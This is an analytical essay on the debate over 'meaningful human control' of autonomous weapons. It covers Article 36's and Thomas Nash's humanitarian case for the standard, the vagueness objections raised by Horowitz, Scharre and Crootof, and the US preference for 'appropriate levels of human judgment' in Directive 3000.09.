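# Criticisms of "Meaningful Human Control" over Weapons and of Thomas Nash's Humanitarian Case for It

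## What Article 36 proposed and how Thomas Nash argued for it

"Meaningful human control" is a standard that campaigners want governments to write into international law. It would require people who use weapons to keep substantive rather than nominal control over each attack. Article 36, a British campaign group, began campaigning for it in 2013, and Thomas Nash, then its director, made the moral case for it to governments in May 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the phrase, including in the headline of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a warning to governments dated 18 November. The critics include the United States government, military analysts and a well-known roboticist, and their objections differ.

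### Autonomous weapons and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Some weapons already come close to this. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, uses the sensor-fused munition as its main example. A commander chooses an area of ground and fires. The munition then searches that area for anything that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match without anyone having picked that particular vehicle. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus also has a warm engine and could fit the profile.

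International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, has no rule made for such weapons, but it binds anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to target only the military. Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause civilians excessive harm relative to the military gain, and the duty of precautions requires feasible care to spare them. The main modern text is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated centre's legal handbook, explains that many of the protective rules apply only if an operation counts as an attack. Article 49 of the Protocol, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict*, defines an attack as any violent act against the adversary, whether in offence or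 defence.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold a first meeting of experts, and meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The forum works by consensus, and Wareham (2014) points out in *Report on Activities*, her account of the first meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that any one government could have blocked the mandate. Campaigners still liked the forum because it had set a precedent in 1995, when CCW members pre-emptively banned blinding lasers.

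### Nash, Moyes and the phrase

Nash came to the subject from campaigning against cluster bombs. A New Zealander, he coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 until January 2011 and led the campaign for the 2008 treaty that bans those weapons (*Campaigners grateful to outgoing CMC coordinator*, Cluster Munition Coalition, 2011). In 2011 he set up Article 36 with Richard Moyes, a colleague from the same campaign. In a 2014 interview with UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, he recalled that they wanted to be free to take up any weapons issue that needed attention. The group shares its name with the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

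Nash also sat on the leadership body of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* quotes him calling a pre-emptive ban "both necessary and achievable", provided governments acted at once.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, and more from Moyes than from Nash. Future of Life Institute's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017) credits Moyes with coining it. Article 36 says only, on its staff page, that he promoted it as "an organising term". Article 36 (2016) likewise presented the phrase as a way to structure a debate, without claiming to settle it.

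Nash had documented what cluster bombs did to people in Lebanon. No army had yet fielded fully autonomous weapons, so there were no victims to document, and the case for acting early had to rely much more on principle than the case against cluster bombs had.

### The policy paper of April 2013

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. In *Killer Robots* (2013), it made that ban part of a wider demand for a positive legal obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

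Article 36's immediate target was British policy. Lord Astor, a defence minister, had told Parliament in March 2013 that weapons systems would "always be under human control". But Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, a Ministry of Defence paper from 2011, described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The paper said it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human, and that "this would be entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. It acknowledged that proportionality and distinction would be difficult "for a machine to solve", but predicted that the necessary artificial intelligence would exist in less than 15 years.

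Article 36 objected to treating the legal rules as problems a machine could solve. A commander who applies the rule of proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, and nobody can state in general how much harm is too much. Lawyers and governments disagree about what counts as harm or advantage and how to treat missing information. Somebody has to make a moral judgment, and the law develops as people make these judgments and argue over them afterwards. On this view, a machine that applied the rules would change the law itself, however well it performed.

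The group also argued, more philosophically, that the rules of war have force because people who could break them repeatedly choose to comply, and that hardly anyone would want to deploy a machine with that freedom. This seems the weaker of the two arguments. A civilian survives whether or not the machine that spares them could have done otherwise, so a reader who cares mainly about casualties could accept the point about choice and still not be persuaded.

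Having faulted the ministry for vagueness, Article 36 had to say what it wanted instead. "Human control" alone would exclude almost nothing, since some person always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. The group therefore listed requirements, while leaving the list open to additions:

- Information: the operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why any specific object has come up as a target, of the mission's objectives, and of the immediate and longer-term effects of an attack in that setting.
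- Action: a human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

Article 36's argument for meaningful human control depends mostly on the information an operator has. Its memo of November 2013 imagined an operator who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. That operator takes a positive action every time, so having a human in the loop does not guarantee human control.

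It is harder to say how much information is enough. The commander who fires a sensor-fused munition, for example, does not know which vehicle it will hit. The munition fails the first requirement if the commander must know why that particular vehicle became a target, but it may pass if knowing the stored target profile in advance is enough. Article 36 leaned towards the second reading when it wrote about existing weapons. It reasoned that when a weapon searches a small, fixed area for a short time, a commander should know what else is in the area and be able to judge the risk to civilians. Users of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, can set similar limits by programming it to begin searching only at a given point or to accept targets only inside a set box. Even so, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor the missile's engagement until impact, as Article 36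 (2014) noted in a briefing for the first CCW meeting. Nor did the group declare the existing munitions acceptable. It complained that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the munitions' target profiles.

The last part of the proposal, that control be exercised "over individual attacks", has a legal basis. Commanders must judge distinction and proportionality for each attack, so control has to operate at the same level to support those judgments. One attack may strike several objects. But according to Article 36, control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that each require timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. The group feared that without such a limit, better sensors would be used to justify letting weapons operate over ever wider areas for ever longer periods.

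Article 49 sets no limit in space or time on a single attack, so a government could describe a week of strikes across a province as one attack and claim to have controlled it. Article 36 conceded that the boundaries of an individual attack needed further discussion. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, raised the related problem that people might use "meaningful human control" to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. Each reading could be valid, but speakers would have to say which they meant.

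### Nash's argument in Geneva

The CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons from 13 to 16 May 2014. On the first day, Boillot (2014) presented Article 36's legal demand in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, asking for a new treaty that would establish the positive obligation and thereby prohibit systems that could not meet it. The next day, three legal scholars saw no need for such a treaty. As Wareham summarised them, Nils Melzer called existing law "adequate", Matthew Waxman called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate, and Marco Sassòli expected that computers would one day be able to tell civilians from combatants.

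Nash replied on the morning of Thursday 15 May 2014 (Article 36's published text misprints the year as 2015). In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, Nash (2014) began by arguing that humanitarian law binds human commanders and requires them to make "deliberative case by case judgements" about the legality of individual attacks. New weapons may affect how commanders reach those judgments, he said, but a person must always make them. He warned against any talk of weapons deciding whether an attack is lawful.

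His opponents could accept nearly all of that. The American delegation told the same meeting that weapons systems do not make decisions and that people set the criteria machines apply. Thilo Marauhn, a German lawyer, considered the launch of the attack the decisive moment for responsibility. A commander who releases a weapon to search a wide area for a long time has also made a judgment, though only at the start. To rule out such a release, Nash needed a further premise about how closely human thought must follow what the weapon does.

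Nash based his case on the principles of humanity. He told the delegates that it is "not enough" to ask whether such weapons could be used in compliance with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Those rules, like human rights law, rest on the principles of humanity, which "can be seen to require deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". Without meaningful human control, he argued, that reasoning is no longer possible. He concluded that states should prohibit both weapons that do not allow such control and attacks that take place without it, and that a new legal instrument "seems necessary" to make this explicit. He added that states need a shared understanding of meaningful human control before they can properly review new weapons.

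Nash pointed to Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had spoken the day before, for the link between humanity and deliberation. In a passage that Stanford CIS reproduces, Asaro argued that a machine cannot consider the value of the lives it is about to end. If the law still lets it kill, he argued, "then we all lose dignity", much as slavery degrades everyone and not only the enslaved. The concern extended beyond campaigners. A week earlier, the ICRC (2014) had published a report on its own expert meeting that left open whether humanity and public conscience permit machines to make life-and-death decisions, even where the weapons could comply with the law.

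This argument does not depend on how many civilians an autonomous weapon would kill. This helps it justify acting before the technology exists, but it is also the argument's main weakness. Even a machine with a perfect record would fail if humanity in war requires a person to think about a death before causing it, but that conclusion does not follow if humanity chiefly means that fewer people suffer. Nash cautiously offered his reading as "one way to consider" the question, and he did not derive it from any treaty text.

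### The Martens clause

The treaty text closest to his purpose is the Martens clause, which covers cases that no specific treaty rule reaches. The ICRC's legal casebook entry, *Martens Clause*, traces it to Fyodor Martens, who introduced it in the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention as a compromise over fighters without prisoner-of-war status. Bodleian Libraries quotes the modern version in Additional Protocol I, under which civilians and combatants remain protected by principles based on custom, on "the principles of humanity" and on "the dictates of public conscience".

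Nash gave the Martens Clause a single sentence, agreeing with those who thought it "of course relevant here", but it supports his argument. No treaty rule mentions autonomous weapons, and under the clause, conduct is not permitted just because no treaty prohibits it. If the principles of humanity require human deliberation, an attack without it becomes legally doubtful even when it satisfies all the rules on the conduct of hostilities.

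Delegates and experts disagreed sharply about the clause's legal force. By Wareham's account, Melzer denied that it was a binding rule, and Waxman denied that it added any requirement. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, thought autonomous weapons were the "exact kind of situation" it was designed for. The ICRC recalled that the International Court of Justice had found it effective for dealing with fast-changing technology. The United States read it as a reminder that customary principles still apply, and objected that the law would otherwise change with every swing in public opinion.

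Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* reports that Charli Carpenter, a political scientist on the group's delegation, presented a poll at a side event in which 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons. A modest majority in one country is weak evidence of a "public conscience", but the American reading leaves those words in the clause with very little effect. The clause doesn't specify what humanity demands, so it doesn't support Nash's premise on that point. His request for a new treaty suggests that he did not expect the clause to settle the matter.

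The phrase still did well in Geneva. Wareham, writing for the campaign, found that only India and the United States seemed hesitant about it by the final session. In the chair's more reserved account, many speakers thought the notion could be useful, and others wanted further study. Article 36 was flexible about the wording. In its briefing for the meeting, it listed "significant", "appropriate" and "necessary" as possible substitutes for "meaningful", and accepted "human judgement" as a name for the same or a similar idea.

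Critics object to the proposal on three grounds. Some hold that the word "meaningful" gives a commander or a court nothing definite to apply. The United States disputes the word "control", and its Directive 3000.09 instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The roboticist Ronald Arkin questions whether a person must make the decision if a machine would spare more civilians.

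## Is "meaningful" too vague to be a rule?

Delegates left the 2014 meeting in Geneva with a popular phrase but no agreed definition of it. The following March, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre published a primer on the phrase, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a definition, the phrase might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, it would shift the argument to what "meaningful" means. It could also make the problem of autonomy look solved while governments understood the solution differently. At worst, diplomats who relied on it could end up with flawed policy.

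Diplomats routinely accept ambiguous phrases, so the serious part of the charge is that vagueness could lead to flawed policy. The primer's discussion of rival definitions suggests that governments might adopt a standard so strict that it bans weapons nobody objects to, including some that make civilian casualties less likely.

### Testing definitions against weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre therefore proposed that a definition of meaningful human control must not rule out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. Governments would be unlikely to adopt a definition that did. They also argued that campaigners are mainly worried about future weapons, so a definition that condemns many present ones has probably missed what is new about autonomy. The definition also has to work at sea and in the air, as well as for soldiers storming a building.

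Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range is exercising control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide, sensors and computers supply all the information about the target, and a computer in the missile steers it after launch. Unlike an operator who presses a button on cue, the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the missile and the wider situation, and judges whether this particular shot is lawful.

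A different difficulty is that soldiers cannot call back a thrown stone or an ordinary shell, and commanders can abort or redirect only some modern weapons in flight. Operators have to control the rest before launch, which requires knowing how the weapon behaves in given conditions and what its limits are.

Defensive systems are the hardest cases for a strict definition. At least 30 countries have systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when a person would react too slowly. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so that they can switch it off, but nobody has to approve each shot.

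The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that favours limits on military robots, had proposed three minimum standards in May 2014:

- A commander needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the area under attack, and a way to respond if anything there changes after the planning.
- Someone must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target, the need to attack it and the likely accidental effects.
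- There must be a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

The pilot firing beyond visual range lacks full awareness of the target area. The defensive systems exist because there is no time to deliberate. An ordinary shell fails the requirement that someone be able to abort an attack. Scharre had already concluded in July 2014, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, that a strict reading would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult".

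Article 36's 2013 list does better because it asks only for "adequate" information. Horowitz and Scharre took this to mean enough information about the target, the weapon and the context for a person to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. No single person needs all of this information. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target can rely on the lawyers and staff officers who approved it, and they are responsible for their part.

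But "adequate" passes the test largely because it is looser. Almost no attack meets the fairly clear standard of "full" awareness. Requiring "adequate" information fits what armed forces already do, but it doesn't specify how much information is enough. A precise definition that also fits every accepted weapon, from the catapult to missile defence, may be too much to ask for.

The test also relies heavily on current practice. Armies used cluster munitions for decades before the 2008 treaty that Nash campaigned for, so long use doesn't make a weapon acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre protect only uncontroversial weapons, which helps, but people can lose control of those too. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Scharre considered people's incomplete understanding of the system a major factor. A definition that passes the test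 might be acceptable to governments but may still be too lenient.

From the accepted cases, Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

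The primer ends by leaving open whether meaningful human control is "even the right concept". CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (April 2015) used the components to describe control over today's weapons and took no position on whether governments should adopt the concept.

The components are open to the same complaint about vagueness. In the law article *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) predicted that governments would stop arguing about "meaningful" and argue instead about "informed" decisions, "sufficient" information and "proper" training. The Harpy, for example, is an Israeli aircraft that loiters over a wide area and destroys enemy radars. In 2014, Scharre counted it as one of only two fully autonomous weapons in existence. The three components don't settle whether knowing that it attacks only radars, and roughly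 where the enemy keeps them, gives a commander sufficient information. One lawyer might say it does, while another could reply that nobody has looked at what stands next to the radar the Harpy will eventually strike.

### Control over what?

Even a perfect definition of "meaningful" would leave open what people must control. UNIDIR asked whether it is the weapon, its critical functions or the individual attack. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) also pointed out that control, in military terms, covers a series of steps: collecting intelligence, identifying a target, weighing proportionality and deciding to attack. It is unclear whether people must have meaningful control at every step. Some would insist that a person decide on each target, while others think it enough to design a system that works reliably and predictably.

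Horowitz and Scharre raised the same problem about levels of command. When a squad enters a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement and a local commander has authorised the mission. Each soldier then decides whether to fire, perhaps in a fraction of a second. All of them make significant decisions. If the senior commander's control is enough, hardly any weapon would be prohibited, because somebody always sets the rules of engagement, but if a person must decide on every shot, the defensive systems would be prohibited.

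Crootof describes how differently governments could interpret the same words. One might require human approval of each action a weapon takes, another might accept a supervisor with a veto, and a third might regard the original programming as enough control. She illustrates the third view with a report that an American delegate had implied in 2014 that people would control autonomous weapons because they had programmed them. She illustrates the first with Nash's remarks in Geneva, but Nash spoke of deliberation over individual attacks, and Article 36 had accepted that one attack may strike several objects. If a specialist can take the phrase to demand more than its promoters had written, governments with opposing interests will surely disagree about it even more.

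### Article 36's reply

Richard Moyes answered the critics in a background paper for the CCW meeting of April 2016. He argued that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button on cue is not control in any real sense. He concluded that some control is necessary and that it has to be substantial. "Meaningful" marks that threshold, and governments have to negotiate where it lies. Article 36 argued that they would have to do the same work if the word were "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary". It still preferred "meaningful", partly because the word is general and suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. Less persuasively, it suggested that some critics disliked the phrase because governments had not come up with it.

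Heather Roff, who worked with Moyes on the concept, later wrote that he privately called it a "political concept" meant to bring governments to the negotiating table. In her essay, *Magnifying human confusion*, written for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law after a 2024 conference in Vienna, she also complained that ten years of debate had produced little clarity. Moyes's remark fits the 2016 paper, in which the group largely accepts that the phrase shifts the debate to what "meaningful" means, and treats that shift as the phrase's purpose. This justifies the phrase as a diplomatic agenda but not yet as a legal rule, because a commander or a court would need to know what the negotiators had decided.

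Moyes went some way towards meeting that need with four key elements:

- The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works.
- Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the context.
- There must be timely human judgment and action, and a potential for timely intervention.
- A framework of accountability must cover the commander and also the people who produce the technology and supply the information.

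Unlike the 2013 list, this one includes requirements for the machine itself and covers how long it operates. Information about a target area goes out of date, so a weapon that operates for longer may need someone who can stop it. Article 36 says only that this "may" be necessary, so ordinary shells can still meet the requirements.

Moyes also argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of operation always means less control, because people and vehicles move in and out of the area and the commander's intentions may change. The environments must be equally complex because a wide stretch of sea can be easier to understand than a small piece of land. His argument provides a way to compare how closely two uses of a weapon are controlled, which the word "meaningful" alone does not, but it doesn't establish how much control is enough.

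### How autonomy could stretch an "attack"

Horowitz and Scharre had asked why control should apply to individual attacks. Moyes answered that Additional Protocol I attaches duties to each attack. He added that if people judged only a whole campaign, they could find it lawful on balance even though some of its strikes broke the law.

His worry was that autonomous weapons would gradually change what counts as an attack. Suppose a weapon strikes a group of fighting vehicles one after another. If they are close together and the commander knows the area, it seems reasonable to treat this as one attack on one military objective. But if the same vehicles are spread over a wider and wider area, the commander knows less and less about what lies between them, until at some point the legal assessment is no longer reasonable. Existing law doesn't specify where that point is.

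Moyes used this to answer governments that consider national reviews of new weapons sufficient. Reviewers ask whether a weapon can be used lawfully in attacks. If the weapon has led people to accept a broader idea of an attack, the reviewers are judging it by a standard it helped loosen.

The example partly answers the charge of vagueness. People who think existing law is enough rely on the terms "attack" and "specific military objective", and those terms also leave unclear how much a commander must know about the ground between the vehicles. But Article 36 admitted that its four elements do not immediately provide the answer. It claimed only that the elements would make governments recognise the question and give them a framework for working on it.

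UNIDIR noted that international humanitarian law treaties use the terms "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining them, and doubted that meaningful human control needed a precise definition. Crootof went further and argued that imprecision can be useful, because governments often find it easier to agree on a broad principle and work out its content later.

One of Crootof's examples also shows the drawback of a general rule. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already unlawful because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that this was not true of "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons did not settle the dispute, and campaigners went on to win a 1997 treaty that specifically banned anti-personnel mines. A rule requiring meaningful human control would probably work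 similarly, excluding the button-presser but leaving the Harpy in dispute until governments agreed on something more specific. In the meantime, Crootof argues, nobody should interpret the principle in a way that weakens distinction, proportionality or precautions.

### Another adjective, or more detailed rules?

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published a decade after Moyes's paper, Holland Michel (2026) blamed the word "meaningful" for a major part of the deadlock in Geneva. Supporters of a ban take it to imply a hand on the trigger, while others would say that an engineer who writes part of the targeting software exercises control. Holland Michel also found the word too passive, because an army could provide a responsible chain of command and an off switch without requiring anyone to think hard about a particular attack.

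The proposed replacement is "mindful" human control, which requires the user to be attentive, undistracted and aware of their own biases and tiredness. For example, a weapon's interface might make the user check another source for signs of civilians nearby before approving an attack.

The complaint about passivity is a good one, though it applies less to Article 36, whose elements include human judgment and action. "Mindful" also has problems as a legal standard. Holland Michel says it is impossible to rush a mindful act, but the fighter pilot has only seconds, and defensive systems exist because people are too slow. A commander can also be fully attentive and still know too little about the target area. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the term, and suggests that investigators could use mindfulness as a yardstick after an incident. That seems a better use, since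 they could ask whether a particular user paid attention.

Governments had already tried another adjective. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's group of governmental experts, a draft dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates had debated the new adjective's meaning that September. Campaigners did not mind the change. Article 36 (2024) treated similar wording in an earlier draft as equivalent to "meaningful human control", and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) considered the substance more important than "the specific term".

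The December draft spells out what the phrase requires in a list of measures. A person in a responsible chain of command must assess the legal obligations. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can neutralise itself. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. These measures cover the variables that matter for Moyes's vehicles, but the draft sets no figure for any of them. It also uses words such as "adequately" and "significantly", which invite the same dispute as "meaningful".

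That dispute continued into the last week of talks. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that the revised draft uses "material" because words like "substantially" are unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much clearer. Even so, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Vague language did not prevent agreement, though Holland Michel's diagnosis might suggest it would. But France had reminded delegates that week that the text was not a treaty, and governments can agree to loose wording more easily when it doesn't bind them.

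More definite rules are possible. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, intended purpose or current use, which can change. A civilian bus that has been carrying soldiers may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes. A commander could apply this restriction without deciding what "meaningful" means. Earlier drafts included it, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

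## Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

The United States set its own standard in November 2012, before Article 36 published its policy paper, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch, in a critical review of the directive's 2023 edition, acknowledged that no other country had made such a detailed policy public at the time. The directive calls for human "judgment", and American diplomats have repeatedly objected in Geneva to the word "control".

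### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The department kept the judgment requirement when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

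The more concrete requirements concern testing, training and interfaces. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and test it again after software changes. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time its commander intended must break off or ask for further human input. Operators need training in what the system can and cannot do. The interface must be easy for operators to understand, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

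Some weapons also need approval from senior officials. The 2012 text exempts three groups:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as those on uncrewed platforms don't start choosing new targets when they lose contact with their operators.
- Autonomous weapons that people supervise and that defend crewed bases or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, but not weapons that select people as targets.
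- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack.

For anything else, two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, and even one that searches for and attacks enemy soldiers could enter service if it passed the reviews. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, including the check that the design leaves room for human judgment, except for its legal part.

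It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Perhaps the department had built nothing that needed it, but when campaigners asked in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

The 2023 edition added a requirement that a weapon stay within the geographic area its commander intended, in addition to the existing limit on time. Substantial changes to an existing weapon's algorithms or targets can now trigger a new review. The department also deleted several references to "control", including a phrase about losing control of a system to unauthorised people. An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 primer on meaningful human control and by then a Pentagon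 official, presented the new edition to reporters. According to Breaking Defense, he told them that the approval requirements had not changed.

### The American case against "control"

The United States explained its reasons in a working paper for the Geneva talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which argues that the key issue is whether a machine carries out the intentions of the people who use it. An accidental attack on civilians or friendly forces goes against those intentions. A strike on an authorised target can too, if the two sides have agreed a ceasefire since the commander authorised it.

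The officials chose "appropriate" because it is flexible. The right amount of human judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Defensive systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be better there. The officials expected such cases to multiply as the technology improved.

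Patriot is an awkward example because the officials also cited its attacks on friendly aircraft. They concluded that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent such mistakes. That may be right, but it means that a weapon can warrant less human involvement and still be poorly understood by the people using it. The word "appropriate" doesn't help a commander tell when there is too little involvement or understanding.

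The officials also argued that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself", and is useful when it serves the rules in existing treaties. Those treaties protect civilians through distinction, proportionality and precautions, and set no general standard for how people control weapons.

Article 36 could accept most of this, since it based its demand for control on the judgments that the same rules require of commanders. It replies that a legal judgment needs control to take effect. If a commander decides that an attack on a column of vehicles is lawful only while the column stays outside a village, that decision protects the villagers only if the commander can make the weapon keep to that limit, perhaps by confining it to an area or calling off the attack.

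The objection seems stronger against Nash's 2014 speech, where he argued that human deliberation matters even if a machine would comply with the rules. But he was defending moral reasoning about each attack, which "judgment" describes better than "control" does, so the American term would suit his argument from humanity.

The officials also denied that autonomy necessarily reduces control. Hellfire and Javelin missiles home in on targets that people have identified. The HARM missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell search for types of target that people have programmed into them. All four let people decide when, where and how to use force without steering the weapon throughout. The officials considered them better at carrying out human intentions than weapons without such technology.

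These examples involve two kinds of control. A soldier who fires a Javelin has chosen a particular tank. SMArt 155 is a sensor-fused munition, so the soldiers who fire it have chosen only an area and a type of target. They have more control over what they destroy than they would with a barrage of ordinary shells. But they have less control than the Javelin's user over which particular object the munition hits, which was Article 36's worry about such weapons.

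The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control from the pilot when a jet is about to fly into the ground, and returns it once the danger has passed. Taking control away serves the pilot's intentions here. The system is only a partial analogy for weapons, though, because pilots almost always want to avoid the ground, while a commander's wish to strike a target may depend on who is near it.

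The officials said that people are responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever weapon they use. They described machines as "not intervening moral agents", so a commander cannot pass the blame to one. This principle identifies who must answer for an attack, but it doesn't ensure that the person knew enough to foresee the outcome. A commander might reasonably launch a well-tested weapon that then kills people in a way nobody predicted. The commander would still be responsible for the launch, but it would be hard to blame anyone for the deaths. Article 36's list reduces this problem by requiring adequate information as well as accountability.

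Finally, the officials warned that technology would soon make any new international standard obsolete. They recommended that governments share practices and review their own weapons under the general principles of the law of war. Their worry is reasonable for detailed technical rules, such as a maximum operating time for a certain kind of drone, but it is a much weaker objection to a general requirement. The American standard is itself general, and it remained in the 2023 directive after a decade of rapid technical change.

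### The operator who presses a button

The United States and Article 36 both use the example of an operator who presses a button on cue. The United States argues that the operator may have meaningful control over every aspect of the weapon but still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by approving its recommended strikes reflexively. Article 36 says the operator in its own example has no real control.

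American officials and Article 36 agree that something has gone wrong when an operator lacks knowledge and judgment, but they disagree about what to call it. The officials use "control" to mean roughly the ability to operate the machine, and they treat judgment as separate. Article 36 counts knowledge and judgment as part of control, so in its view an operator without them has very little control.

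Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of suspected fighters in Gaza, is a real counterpart to the example. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write that operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each name before authorising a strike. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it recommended targets and people carried out the attacks. But Mako and Al-Thani take it as a warning that "appropriate" judgment can become nominal when a machine produces more targets than people can properly consider. A treaty that required only human approval would have the same problem.

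Much of the dispute is about wording. Nash told governments in April 2016 that judgment implies some control. Human Rights Watch defends "control" because the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act that carries it out. Article 36 accepted "human judgement" as a possible name for its idea in 2014. American officials have also suggested practical measures that Article 36 would recognise as ways of exercising control, such as confining an autonomous weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, like an enemy headquarters complex, or programming it to react only to signals that civilian objects generally don't emit.

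Supporters of the American position sometimes exaggerate how much it differs from meaningful human control. Mako and Al-Thani suggest that a rigid requirement for such control could keep operators "in constant manual mode", but Article 36 has never asked for that. Its standard allows some weapons that search for targets themselves.

### Is there a minimum, and does it bind?

A more substantial disagreement is whether every attack needs some minimum level of human involvement. The United States opposes a fixed threshold. Human Rights Watch complains that neither edition of the directive explains what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides, and critics of "meaningful human control" make much the same complaint about the word "meaningful".

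Still, "meaningful" sets a higher minimum than "appropriate". Nobody can sensibly call purely nominal control meaningful, but an official could decide that the appropriate level of human judgment for some function of a weapon is close to none. That might be a good decision for a gun that shoots down missiles, but the word "appropriate" alone would also permit it for a weapon that attacks people.

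The two standards also apply at different points. The American standard governs design, and a weapon meets it if people can exercise judgment when they use it. A separate clause requires them to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. Article 36 calls for control over each attack, so a well-designed weapon would not be enough if its commander knew too little about the target area that day. Mako and Al-Thani say that commanders must in practice be able to intervene and override the system. The 2012 text is less demanding, since it requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions but not necessarily the ability to recall a weapon already in flight.

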